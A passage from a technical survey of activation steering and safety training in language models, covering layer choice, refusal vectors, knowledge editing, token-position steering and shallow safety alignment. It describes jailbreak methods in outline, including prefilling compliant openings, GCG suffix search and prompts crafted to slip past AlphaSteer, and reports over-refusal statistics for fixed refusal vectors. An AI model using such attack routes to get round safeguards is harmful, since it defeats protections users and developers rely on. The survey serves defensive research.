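where B is the variation between the groups, W the variation within them, and σ a factor that scales the variation within them. As σ grows, D falls and TopoSteer's score rises. In a two-dimensional example, Nguyen and colleagues increased σ from 0.6 to 2.4, which lowered D from 0.98 to 0.78 and raised their own score from 4.8 to 19.2.

They prove that the two measures always move in opposite directions along this scale. That shows the rules can disagree, but not which one is right. It is not obvious why the average difference should work better at a layer where the individual differences vary more, and one might expect it to work worse. Nguyen and colleagues themselves warn that a high score can come from two separate clusters, in which case the average falls between them and represents neither. To detect this, they check what share of the tree's length comes from its longest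 line.

The case for the score therefore rests on experiments with five models and six traits, steering at one, two or three layers. The table shows the probability of the matching answer, averaged over all traits and numbers of layers. Qwen2.5-3B has its own column because it behaved so differently from the other four.

| How the layers were chosen | Qwen2.5-3B | Other four models |
|---|---|---|
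| No steering | 64.3% | 78.1% |
| Separation alone | 59.1% | 81.6% |
| Random, from the middle third | 62.5% | 81.2% |
| LayerNavigator | 64.9% | 82.3% |
| TopoSteer | 62.3% | 83.1% |
| TopoSteer, differences scaled to length one | 76.4% | 82.8% |

In the other four models, all the rules came within two percentage points of one another. Choosing a layer at random from the middle third achieved about three fifths of the best improvement. Most of the benefit came from steering a middle layer, and the more elaborate rules added little.

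On Qwen2.5-3B, only the last version of TopoSteer helped much, and three of the other methods did worse than no steering. Choosing the layers with the best separation worked worst, which fits the earlier finding that the layer where a probe works best is often a poor place to steer.

That last version beat LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 comparisons and tied one, while the original version won seven, tied one and lost seven. This result fits poorly with the case for the score. Nguyen and colleagues argued for it partly because older rules ignore the lengths of the differences, but scaling every difference to length one also discards those lengths.

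Steering sometimes reduced fluency. When the length-one version selected three layers of Qwen2.5-32B for a trait called alliance building, the probability of the matching answer rose from 92.0% to 94.7%, but perplexity rose from 3.8 to 16.8. Average accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed little.

TopoSteer saves time because it needs no test runs. It took 8.4 minutes per model on average for all six tasks, compared with 15.9 minutes for W2S-Multi, which steers at candidate layers, measures the results and learns which layers suit each prompt. W2S-Multi averaged 81.3% and TopoSteer 78.9%. This comparison used TopoSteer's original version, and the length-one version averaged 81.5% in the same settings. Even so, seven or eight minutes is a small saving for a developer who will use the chosen layer in every conversation, so there is a strong case for direct testing.

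### Changing the form of the push

A good layer does not solve the main problem with adding a refusal vector, which is that the same push applies to harmless requests. Sheng and colleagues' method, AlphaSteer, replaces the fixed vector with one that depends on the current activation:

h → h + λΔh

Here Δ is a matrix chosen so that Δh is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal vector r for harmful ones.

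To meet the first condition, they collect activations from many harmless prompts and find the directions in which these activations are close to zero. Those directions make up the *null space*. A matrix P keeps only the part of an activation that lies in the null space. They then set Δ = MP and use regularised least squares, a standard fitting method, to find the M that brings MPh closest to r on harmful prompts.

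Suppose an activation has two coordinates and every harmless prompt gives (x, 0) for some x. P sets the first coordinate to zero and keeps the second. A harmless activation of (5, 0) becomes (0, 0), which gives no push whatever M is. A harmful activation of (3, 2) becomes (0, 2), which M can turn into r. Real activations rarely have directions with exactly no variation, so Sheng and colleagues treat the directions with the least variation as if they had none. Harmless prompts therefore still get a small push.

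The tests of AlphaSteer covered seven kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. They measured needless refusals with the XSTest questions that sound dangerous but are safe. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model and method | Jailbreaks blocked | Safe XSTest questions answered | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no steering | 48.0% | 92.4% | 81% |
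| With the fixed refusal vector | 100.0% | 4.0% | 65% |
| With AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 91.2% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no steering | 20.6% | 97.2% | 96% |
| With the fixed refusal vector | 100.0% | 71.6% | 1% |
| With AlphaSteer | 97.3% | 95.6% | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B, no steering | 24.7% | 82.0% | 79% |
| With the fixed refusal vector | 99.4% | 6.0% | 0% |
| With AlphaSteer | 98.2% | 79.2% | 79% |

The fixed vector blocked nearly every jailbreak, but also made Llama and Gemma refuse almost all the safe questions and left Qwen and Gemma unable to do the mathematics. AlphaSteer blocked almost as many jailbreaks and left ordinary use nearly unchanged. The share of safe questions Llama answered was 87 percentage points higher with AlphaSteer, although both methods push towards the same refusal vector. A developer comparing layers with only the fixed vector might have concluded that refusal steering was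 unusable.

Steering that depends on the prompt does not always work so well. CAST, an earlier method, adds the refusal vector only when an activation resembles those of known harmful prompts. All three models scored 0% on GSM8K with CAST. Sheng and colleagues attribute this to CAST misclassifying mathematics problems as harmful requests.

The evidence on attacks is weaker. When attacks on Llama hid the request in a cipher, AlphaSteer blocked only 63% of them, and none of the seven kinds of jailbreak was designed to get around AlphaSteer. An attacker who knew how it worked could look for harmful prompts whose activations stay within the range of harmless ones, where the push is close to zero by design.

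### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Researchers often study a behaviour by first finding the layers responsible for it, and it seems natural to intervene at the same layers. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this idea on factual knowledge. They located facts with a method called *causal tracing*, which works as follows:

1. The model completes a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". It gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
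2. The researchers add noise to the vectors for the words "Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001.
3. They run the noisy version again but restore the original activations at one token and a few neighbouring layers. If the probability recovers, those activations carried information about the fact.

They then edited the same facts with ROME, a method that changes a single weight matrix in one layer. An edit might make the model state that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. They scored success as

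(p_after − p_before)/(1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. A score of 1 means that the edit raised it as far as possible.

For 652 facts in GPT-J, an older 28-layer model, the tracing results barely helped predict which edits would succeed. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits in this model, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13).

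ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from failures there. The 94.7% therefore does not show that editors must choose a layer precisely. ROME's nearly uniform success also left little for tracing to predict, but the conclusion still held for editing methods that succeeded less uniformly. Across four methods and five types of edit, including erasing a fact, tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation.

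Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model builds up at other layers. This is plausible because each layer adds to the residual stream. Causal tracing may correctly identify the layers that normally supply a fact, even though edits at many other layers could supply a different fact.

### The same question in diffusion language models

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared tracing and editing in LLaDA and Dream, two models that write by filling in masked tokens. They moved a four-layer editing window through each model and correlated editing success with tracing strength at the same depth. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream.

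The figure for Dream is low because edits kept working well beyond the early-to-middle layers where causal tracing placed the facts. A poor tracing method does not explain this, since two other ways of locating facts in Dream each had a correlation of 0.98 with causal tracing. For someone choosing a layer, this is a mild failure, because the layers that tracing identified were still good ones, even though it did not show that many others would also work.

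Park and Jo compared averages for each group of layers, whereas Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing a particular fact helped predict how well editing it would work. Tracing could be a good guide to the best layers on average without being useful for individual facts.

Park and Jo chose their final layers by direct testing. The best window was layers 4 to 7 in Dream but layers 7 to 10 in Qwen2.5, the left-to-right model whose weights Dream's developers used as a starting point. Further training apparently moved the best layers to edit, so a developer should test the layers again after retraining a model.

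They also found that an edit can fail even at the right layer. In LLaDA, edits worked 92% of the time when the new answer was one token long but only 27% of the time when it was four. The original method prepared each edit using a fully masked answer, but during generation the model also processes partly filled answers. When Park and Jo included those in the preparation, success on four-token answers rose to 73% at the same layers. As with AlphaSteer, changing the form of the intervention improved results where choosing a better layer could not.

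### From facts to refusal

There is good reason to expect something similar for refusal. Refusal steering also acts on the residual stream, where a change at one layer can override what others contribute. In the earlier experiments on invented entities and emotions, the best place or direction for detecting something was also often a poor one for changing it. It is therefore reasonable to use a map of the layers involved in refusal to choose which layers to test, but the map is a poor substitute for testing them.

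The details may not carry over to refusal steering. ROME permanently changes how a model responds to one subject, and an edit succeeds if the model produces a particular word or name. A refusal vector acts while the model runs, and it has to work for requests on every subject and throughout a whole reply. Edits to GPT-J worked at almost any layer, but that doesn't imply refusal steering will work over such a wide range. Steering Llama-3-8B towards a trait was much more sensitive to the layer.

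Averages also matter more for refusal than for facts, because a developer usually picks one layer, or a few, to handle every harmful request, while an editor who changes one fact can choose a layer for that fact. Park and Jo's comparison of averages is therefore closer to the developer's decision than Hase and colleagues' predictions for individual facts. Its two very different correlations suggest that locating a behaviour is a better guide to where to steer in some models than in others.

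A useful test for a safeguard would steer at each layer in turn, with the steering strength scaled to the norm of that layer's activations, and measure harmful replies, needless refusals and broken output. It should also include jailbreaks, which disguise harmful requests, because the layer that best separates plainly worded harmful requests from harmless ones may not be the best layer for disguised ones.

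## Steering the prompt, the first token or every generated token

After choosing a layer, a developer must also choose the token positions at which to steer. Steering can be applied while the model processes the prompt, while it generates the reply, or both. Arditi and colleagues steered at every position, and much later work does the same. Experiments from 2026 suggest that this is often unnecessary, and that steering only at the last prompt token can make a model refuse.

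### How much steering each position tolerates

In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the four placements in common use. They computed difference vectors for concepts such as "HTML/CSS attributes" and scaled each one by a factor. For each placement, they looked for the smallest factor at which most replies began to turn into nonsense or repetition.

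| Tokens steered | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

These factors are breaking points, so a usable strength would be lower. Gemma could be steered ten times as strongly on the last prompt token as on the whole prompt before it broke down. This is probably because steering every prompt token distorts all of the prompt's stored entries, which later tokens use, while steering only the last token leaves the other entries intact.

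The total amount of steering is a poor guide to the damage. The limit was a factor of 50 whether the vector was added only to the last prompt token or to every output token, even though steering every output token could add up to 1,600 times the vector over the maximum reply of 32 tokens. Steering the output leaves the prompt's entries intact, which may explain the high tolerance. But damage that builds up slowly would hardly show in 32 tokens, so a longer reply might break down at a lower factor. These limits are only rough estimates, because Gao and colleagues used the round numbers to set the range for other experiments.

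Steering only the output tokens has a drawback for refusal because it starts too late to change the first token of the reply. The model computes the probabilities for that token at the last prompt position, before the steering begins.

### Matching an added instruction with one changed token

An instruction in the prompt, such as "refuse harmful requests", can influence a whole reply without any intervention during generation. Zhu and Zhu asked whether changing a token already in the prompt could have the same effect on attention as adding one.

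Each token that attention can draw on has a key k, which determines its weight a, and a value v, which is the information it contributes. For a query q, which comes from the token being processed, the output is a weighted average:

output = Σ aⱼvⱼ / Σ aⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

Here d is the dimension of the key vectors. Suppose, for simplicity, that values are single numbers. The last prompt token has weight 3 and value 10, and an added instruction token would have weight 1 and value 2. Together they would contribute 3×10 + 1×2 = 32 to the numerator and 3 + 1 = 4 to the denominator. A single token with weight 4 and value 8 contributes the same amounts. Steering can therefore replace the instruction if it raises the last token's weight from 3 to 4 and lowers its value from 10 to 8.

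The difficulty is that adding one vector, r, changes both the key and the value. Zhu and Zhu's theorem requires a direction that changes the token's weight for the current query without changing its value. They build r from one part that moves the value to the required average and another that uses this direction to correct the weight.

The theorem covers one attention head in one layer and holds the rest of the context fixed. A real layer has many heads, and there may be no single vector that suits all of them. The vector is also made for one query, but each later token has its own query. The match still holds for some other queries, and beyond those the error grows at most in proportion to the distance. Longer instructions and more steered positions usually make the match harder to maintain. Measurements on 100 examples in OLMo 3 7B, an open model, showed the same pattern.

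This result makes it plausible that a single steering intervention could act like a prompt, but it does not show that a whole model will behave the same way under both. Zhu and Zhu tested behaviour with ordinary difference vectors, which partly aligned with the vectors they had constructed to match a prompt.

### Steering one to five tokens

Their method, Prefix Steering, starts at the last prompt token, continues for a set number of positions and then stops. With a length of one, it changes only the last prompt token. They compared lengths of one and five with steering throughout the reply, using two sizes each of Qwen3 and OLMo 3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. There were five tasks:

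- responding safely to HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests
- writing with positive sentiment
- writing politely
- putting the final answer to a mathematics problem in a box
- giving that answer in plain text

For the first three tasks, Zhu and Zhu measured lost capability by accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. For the last two, they used accuracy on the mathematics problems themselves. They chose the layer and strength for each model and task on 50 separate examples, taking the setting that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the original accuracy.

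Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the control of full steering and lost less accuracy. On HarmBench with OLMo 3 7B, steering a short span achieved most of the effect, and lengthening the span added a little control but lost more accuracy. Full steering still gave the strongest control in some settings. A written instruction worked well for sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, but steering was better for safety and plain-text answers. These results come from plots that don't list exact scores.

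In one example, a user asked how to synthesise a dangerous opioid. With steering applied only to the last prompt token, the model began with "Sorry" and continued to refuse. This fits the earlier account of critical windows at the start of a reply.

The two formatting tasks need another explanation, because the model first worked through the problem, in a reply of up to 4,096 tokens, and the early steering still influenced how it wrote the last line. The effect may have travelled through the stored entries at the steered positions, which every later token can attend to, or through the text the model had already written. Zhu and Zhu's experiments do not distinguish between these routes. A developer could test this by restoring the original entries after the first generated token while keeping the text. Any effect that remained must have travelled through the text.

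The tests are limited as evidence about safety in three ways. The strengths for ordinary additive steering were 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average length of an activation, so full steering might have done better at a value in between. The tests also did not measure over-refusal, which was a serious problem with the fixed refusal vector in the AlphaSteer experiments and might not show up in MMLU-Pro scores. The model always chose the most probable next token, so the tests do not show how often a single intervention fails when a service samples tokens at random.

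Zhu and Zhu also compared short spans with schedules that reduce the steering strength gradually or adapt it to the current state. On OLMo 3 7B, several of these schedules gave more control than a short span, but none consistently improved both control and accuracy. One of the adaptive methods steers more strongly where steering would change the next-token probabilities more. In earlier work, this method applied most of its strength at the start of the reply.

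All these experiments reused vectors not designed for brief use. *Towards Steering Without Sacrifice* (2026), by Bao, Li and colleagues, instead trains vectors specifically for interventions on a few prompt tokens, as Zhu and Zhu note in their review of related work. Unlike subtracting one average from another, such training could in principle account for how later tokens use the altered entries.

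### Trading positions for strength

If one push replaces many, it usually has to be stronger. Zhu and Zhu derive how much stronger by comparing what the pushes add to an attention head's output. Adding λr at a set of positions contributes λ times their combined attention weight, while adding βr at position j alone contributes β times that position's weight. The two are equal when

β = λ · (Σ aᵢ)/aⱼ

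with the sum running over all the positions in the original set, including j. Suppose a developer steers 128 positions with λ = 0.1 and wants to replace them with one.

| Attention weight of the chosen position | Strength needed there |
|---|---|
| A tenth of each other position's | 127.1 |
| Equal to each other position's | 12.8 |
| Ten times each other position's | 1.37 |

In the last row, the weights add up to 127 + 10 = 137, so the required strength is 0.1 × 137/10 = 1.37. A heavily attended position therefore needs only about a ninth as much strength as an average one.

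The formula uses the attention weights from before steering, but steering changes them. With c as the change in a position's attention score when r is added once, the error is at most

(|c|/4) · [D(|λ| + |β|) + (λ² + β²)·‖W_V r‖]

where D is the largest distance between any two values and W_V is the matrix that turns activations into values. The squared strengths make large pushes risky. Raising β from 1.37 to 12.8 makes the second term about 87 times larger, so the match is much less certain at a position that receives little attention.

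Zhu and Zhu tested the same exchange on HarmBench prompts, replacing steering at 128 positions with λ = 0.1 by steering at one position. Among the strengths they tried, the one from the formula gave the smallest average error in the attention output. They did not use the formula to choose strengths for their behavioural tests, because a push that matched full steering might also reproduce its damage. The required strength also varies between queries, so a fixed push cannot match it for every query.

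The formula suggests one possible explanation for the tenfold gap that Gao and colleagues found for Gemma. If the last token received a tenth of all the attention paid to the prompt, a push there would have to be ten times as strong to have the same effect on attention. However, Gao and colleagues' factors mark the point where replies broke down, and replies can break down at the same point even when the effects on attention differ.

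### Steering a random share of the tokens

Other researchers keep the strength fixed and steer only some of the tokens. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) steered each token with probability p. They wanted Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to produce less toxic text or to express fear or sadness. Their vectors came from sparse autoencoder features that were more active in text showing the target behaviour than in neutral text.

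On Llama, steering half the tokens kept over 95% of the toxicity reduction achieved by steering all of them. For the two emotions, steering 70% of the tokens kept over 75% of the effect. In the toxicity tests on Gemma, perplexity and repetition both rose with the share of tokens steered. The best steering strength tended to rise as that share fell, which is roughly consistent with the formula for trading positions.

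These results are weaker evidence against early steering than they may seem. When each token is steered with probability p = 0.5, about 97% of replies (1 − 0.5⁵) have at least one of their first five tokens steered. At p = 0.1, only 41% do. Random steering could therefore lose its effect at low p either because too few tokens are steered overall or because too few early ones are.

The team also tried steering a block at the start of the sequence. For fear on Llama, random steering at p = 0.5 had about twice the effect of steering a block of 32 tokens at the same p. But the block method makes one random draw per sequence and steers either the whole block or nothing, so at p = 0.5 about half the outputs received no steering. Steering the block every time should therefore have about twice the average effect, matching random steering of half the tokens. The comparison is not evidence that early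 tokens are a poor place to steer.

### Steering where the reply falls behind

A later paper, *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026), used the same two models and three targets to test whether choosing tokens better could achieve more with the same budget, which is the share of tokens a method may steer. Within each comparison, every method used the same vector, layer and strength.

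Their simpler rule, Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP), measures how far each activation points towards the desired behaviour and steers the tokens that score lowest. It sets the cut-off in advance so that the share of steered tokens meets the budget. CFP considers only the current token, so it cannot distinguish a brief lapse from a long drift.

The second rule, Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering or CLABS, adds a memory. It first expresses the token's alignment with the target as ŝ, the number of standard deviations above or below the usual level. It then computes

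e = s* − ŝ

ē = 0.8·(previous ē) + 0.2·e

p = p₀ + 1.0·e + 0.2·ē

where s* = 0.75 is the level to aim for. The error e is the current shortfall, and ē is a running average that covers roughly the last five tokens. CLABS steers the token with probability p, which it limits to between 0 and 1. It adjusts p₀ in advance to meet the budget.

Suppose p₀ is zero and the reply has been on target, so ē is also zero. If the next token's alignment falls to the usual level, e is 0.75, ē becomes 0.15 and the chance of steering is 78%. If alignment stays that low, the chance is 85% on the fifth such token and eventually reaches 90%. Steering is therefore more likely during a long drift than a brief one, but most of that probability comes from the current token.

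Feedback can overshoot because a push improves alignment and so reduces the next push. Eshraghi and colleagues analysed a simplified model in which a fraction φ of the current alignment carries over to the next token and each push adds g. They proved a sufficient condition for stability, which reduces to g ≤ φ at the settings above. This guarantee applies to the simplified model, and real decoding may respond less regularly.

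At equal budgets, CFP and CLABS shifted behaviour more than the other selection rules on both models and all three targets. At the smallest budgets, they had two to three times the effect of random steering or of rules that steer where the next token is uncertain. CLABS did best when the budget was tight. By steering about half the tokens, it achieved 89% to 92% of the full effect on the two emotions.

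The team also checked whether steering against toxicity harmed answers to 200 ordinary instructions. The table gives results for Gemma 2 2B, where GPT-5 mini compared each steered answer with an unsteered one.

| Tokens steered | How chosen | Steered answer preferred | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 23.0 |
| 20% | Random | 51.0% | 25.6 |
| 20% | CFP | 53.0% | 23.1 |
| 20% | CLABS | 52.5% | 22.8 |
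| 50% | Random | 50.1% | 30.2 |
| 50% | CFP | 57.1% | 24.5 |
| 50% | CLABS | 56.2% | 23.9 |
| 80% | Random | 43.5% | 39.9 |
| 80% | CFP | 52.2% | 27.8 |
| 80% | CLABS | 51.0% | 26.5 |
| All | – | 43.2% | 41.2 |

With CLABS, steering 80% of the tokens raised perplexity by 3.5, while steering all of them raised it by 18.2. Most of the increase came from steering the last fifth of the tokens, which mostly already matched the target. Steering a random 80% of the tokens raised perplexity almost as much as steering all of them. This is good evidence that the choice of tokens affects quality, at least for this vector and model.

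Steering towards an emotion was more harmful, and choosing tokens well cannot make up for a steering target that conflicts with the user's request. When the team steered Gemma towards fear at half the tokens, GPT-5 mini chose the steered answer 46.9% of the time with CFP, 44.6% with CLABS and 40.7% with random selection.

The memory in CLABS contributed less than the current-token signal. In a toxicity test with half the tokens steered, random selection lowered the toxicity score by 0.12, memory alone by 0.15, the current token alone by 0.21 and both together by 0.24. The current-token signal gave three quarters of the improvement over random selection that the two achieved together. The standard deviations were 0.02 or 0.03, so the 0.03 gain from adding memory is fairly uncertain.

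### Why toxicity might need later steering

Refusal may have one critical window near the start, as the earlier example of harmful and safe replies suggests. Toxicity may have many small windows, because a model continuing an abusive passage can produce an insult in any sentence, and the abusive prompt remains in its context throughout.

The models also differed. Eshraghi and colleagues used base models, which have not been trained to act as assistants and so have no strong tendency to refuse that a single intervention could trigger. Zhu and Zhu's models could follow a system prompt, so an early intervention may have worked partly by strengthening behaviour that training had already established.

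This explanation is plausible but untested. Politeness and positive sentiment also run through a whole reply, yet steering a short span often controlled them well. The paper does not report where in each reply CLABS steered, and much of the steering may have been near the start. It also does not compare CLABS with a rule that uses the whole budget on the first tokens. Comparing the two on the same models, for both toxicity and refusal, would show whether late steering is needed.

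### Changing the push during a reply

A safeguard can also push in different directions at different points. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, wanted a model to refuse a harmful request and then offer a safe alternative, where refusal steering often produces only a stock phrase. Their method combines a refusal vector with a second vector, which they obtained by subtracting the average activation for brief refusals from the average for refusals with an explanation and an alternative. They then removed the part of the second vector that points along the refusal vector. At output token i, the strengths are

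refusal: λ_r · (1 − √(i/T))

alternative: λ_a · (1 + √(i/T))

where T is the maximum length of the reply. The push towards refusal starts at full strength, falls to half a quarter of the way through and reaches zero at the end. Over the same period, the push towards an alternative doubles. Because the schedule depends on the maximum length, a reply that ends after a quarter of it never gets less than half of the original push towards refusal.

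AltSteer applies this schedule only if the prompt's activations point towards refusal on average across the layers. Kwon and colleagues found that this test separated harmful requests from mathematics problems better than CAST did, which is consistent with CAST's poor mathematics results in the AlphaSteer study. But because the decision depends only on the prompt, the model generates the whole reply without steering if a harmful request is worded so that the average is zero or negative.

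Prefix Steering has a related weakness. It intervenes once, at the start, whatever the request, so only the lingering effect of that intervention can counter harm that emerges 300 tokens later. The long-lasting effect on answer formats is encouraging, but nobody was trying to undo it. An attacker could use the harmless opening described earlier, or ask for a refusal followed by a fictional character's answer.

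A feedback rule checks every token, so it could respond when a reply turns harmful partway through. It would need a signal that still distinguishes harmful from harmless content deep into the reply, but developers usually compute refusal directions at the end of the prompt. CFP and CLABS used signals for toxicity and emotion. The experiments on CFP, CLABS and Prefix Steering did not include attacks that turn harmful partway through.

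## Safety training that acts mainly on the first words of a reply

Prefix Steering changes a model's activations only at the start of a reply. Ordinary safety training also acts mainly on the first words, even though developers apply it to whole replies. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, named this pattern *shallow safety alignment* and linked it to several known attacks. Some researchers have since tried to extend its effect deeper into the reply, and others to make better use of the opening.

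### Measuring the depth

Developers start with a *base model*, which only predicts text, and train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The result is an *aligned model*. Qi and colleagues compared the two token by token. They took 330 harmful instructions from a test set called HEx-PHI and paired each with a harmful answer from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. At each position in the answer, they gave both models the instruction and all the earlier tokens, then compared their probabilities for the next one using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

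D = Σ p_aligned(v) · ln[p_aligned(v)/p_base(v)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and D is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities. If the aligned model gives "I" a probability of 95% and "Sure" 5%, and the base model gives the reverse, D is 2.65.

In both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence between the aligned and base models was much higher at the first few tokens than later. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 to about 0.5 over the first 20 positions. Once a harmful answer has begun, an aligned model continues it much as the base model would.

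A refusal also tends to continue once it has begun, even in a model without safety training. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues made its replies start with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma's base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Training can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than the first words of its replies. In the extreme case, it could reduce the probability of "Sure" to zero, but the model would still be certain to give bomb-making instructions if "Sure" appeared.

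An attacker can make a compliant opening appear by *prefilling*, which means writing the first tokens of the reply and letting the model continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never gave a harmful answer with no prefilled tokens, but it did so 42.1% of the time with five and 57.0% of the time with forty. The theorem on first-token windows predicts this. Some jailbreaks produce a compliant opening indirectly, by searching for a prompt that makes the model likely to begin with words such as "Sure, here is".

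### Why later tokens learn so little

Safety training acts mainly on the first words of a reply partly because people who write example replies hardly ever start to help and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores replies that the model writes itself, so once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it gets almost no practice at recovering from a bad start.

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add an explanation that applies even when the training data contain complete refusals. *Autoregressive consistency* is a model's tendency to continue in the direction the text has already taken. Formally, a base model has this property if, beyond some position, it gives each next token in the data a probability above 1 − ε, for any small ε.

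Training on a refusal minimises −ln p for each token, where p is the probability the model gives that token. This pushes up the token's score (the number the model computes before converting scores to probabilities) with a strength proportional to 1 − p. If the base model gives the opening "I" a probability of 5%, 1 − p is 0.95. If it then gives a later word in the refusal a probability of 99%, 1 − p is only 0.01. Lyu and colleagues prove that when the base model already gives later tokens high probability, those positions contribute little to training, both when the model learns to imitate refusals and when it is trained with a common method that compares safe and unsafe replies. With small enough training steps, the later predictions also stay close to the base model's throughout training.

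Real models meet the assumption only loosely. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but levelled off around 0.5, where the push is still half its maximum. The explanation may still partly hold because training averages over many examples. If half of the training refusals continue with "help" and the base model already gives "help" a probability of 50%, the pushes from these examples cancel out.

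Lyu and colleagues also show that harmful text inserted after a refusal has begun can turn the reply harmful again, so a safe opening does not guarantee that the rest will be safe.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, reaches a similar conclusion for training that scores whole replies. Let hₜ be the expected harm of the finished reply, given its first t tokens. Young proves that position t contributes to the training gradient only through the covariance between hₜ and the gradient of the log-probability of the token chosen there. If every possible token at that position leaves the expected harm unchanged, the covariance is zero and the position contributes nothing. The *harm horizon* is Young's term for the last position that can still affect the harm.

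The zero is exact only if the first few tokens fully determine the harm, but real models sometimes refuse and then comply. All positions also share the same weights, so training driven by the first token can still change later predictions, much as ANT's training on late denoising steps altered early ones. Both theories allow for some protection later in the reply, but they explain why ordinary training tends to provide little of it.

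### Training on recoveries

The most direct remedy is to train on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which ordinary data leave out. Qi and colleagues built 256 examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse immediately. In the other half, they put the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer before the refusal, so that the model learned to break off mid-sentence. They also mixed in harmless requests with the model's original answers to preserve its usual behaviour.

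| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, on HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, on AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, on HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |

GCG is an attack that searches for a string of text to add to the prompt, and AdvBench is another set of harmful requests. The training helped most against prefilling, the attack it imitates. It had little effect on general usefulness. The model won 49.5% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, down from 51.8% before the training.

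Bach and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same model. Recovery training cut the success rate of prefill attacks from 23.0% to 0.8% and of GCG attacks from 51.0% to 1.6%. Their method, which penalises tokens that the base model still favours more than the aligned one does, cut the rates to 0.5% and 0.4%. The GCG figure for the original model had a standard deviation of 42.9 points, so the improvement on GCG is less certain than it looks. The two methods' results are too close to rank them.

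Young derives the expected effect of recovery training beyond the harm horizon. A penalty of strength β for failing to start a recovery multiplies the odds that the next token starts one by e^β. If the base model would recover 1% of the time, β = 5 raises the chance to 60%. If β starts at 5 but shrinks by 2% with each token, the chance is 39% at the tenth token and 2% at the hundredth. Protection at a given depth therefore depends on how heavily the training weights that depth.

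Tests with longer attacks confirm that recovery training has a limited range. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell et al., 2025), recovery-trained models refused only about 40% of the time after 500 harmful tokens, five times the longest opening in the original training. Just 50 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions cut Gemma 2 9B's refusal rate after 100 harmful tokens from 90% to 10%. Recovery training also did not help that model against AutoDAN, an attack that rewrites the prompt. The attack succeeded 94% of the time with recovery training and 92% without it.

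Recovery training also suits models that reason before answering, and *Self-ReSET* (2026) trains them to recover from their own unsafe reasoning.

### Staged training

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, extended safety training beyond a reply's first words without using recovery examples. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of safe and unsafe replies to raise the probability of the safe reply relative to the unsafe one. DPO measures both changes in probability against a frozen copy of the model, called the reference.

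Their method, Staged-Competence, first ranks the pairs by difficulty. For each prompt, it compares the untrained model's own reply, ŷ, with the safe reply y⁺ and the unsafe reply y⁻:

m = cos(ŷ, y⁺) − cos(ŷ, y⁻)

Each cosine measures how similar two replies are in meaning. A pair with a high m is easy, because the model's answer is already similar to the safe reply. The method splits the ranked pairs into three stages and gradually adds harder pairs within each stage. After each stage, the newly trained model becomes the reference for the next.

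To measure depth, the team took 200 unsafe replies and calculated how far training had lowered the log-probability of each token. At positions 20 to 100, the average reduction was 3.3 with ordinary DPO, which made a typical unsafe token about 27 times less likely, and 9.0 with staged training, which made it about 8,000 times less likely. The table shows how often attacks with a 20-token prefill succeeded.

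| Model | Prefill, ordinary DPO | Prefill, staged | GCG, ordinary DPO | GCG, staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 41.6% | 29.1% | 23.6% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.0% | 23.5% | 31.6% | 13.4% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 34.2% | 15.3% | 16.4% | 2.7% |

Across five attacks, the average success rate fell from 37.4% to 20.9%. The stages and the gradual ordering both seem to matter. On Qwen3, the full method reduced prefill success to 23.5%, compared with 43.0% when updating the reference between randomly ordered stages and 44.6% when using gradual ordering without stages.

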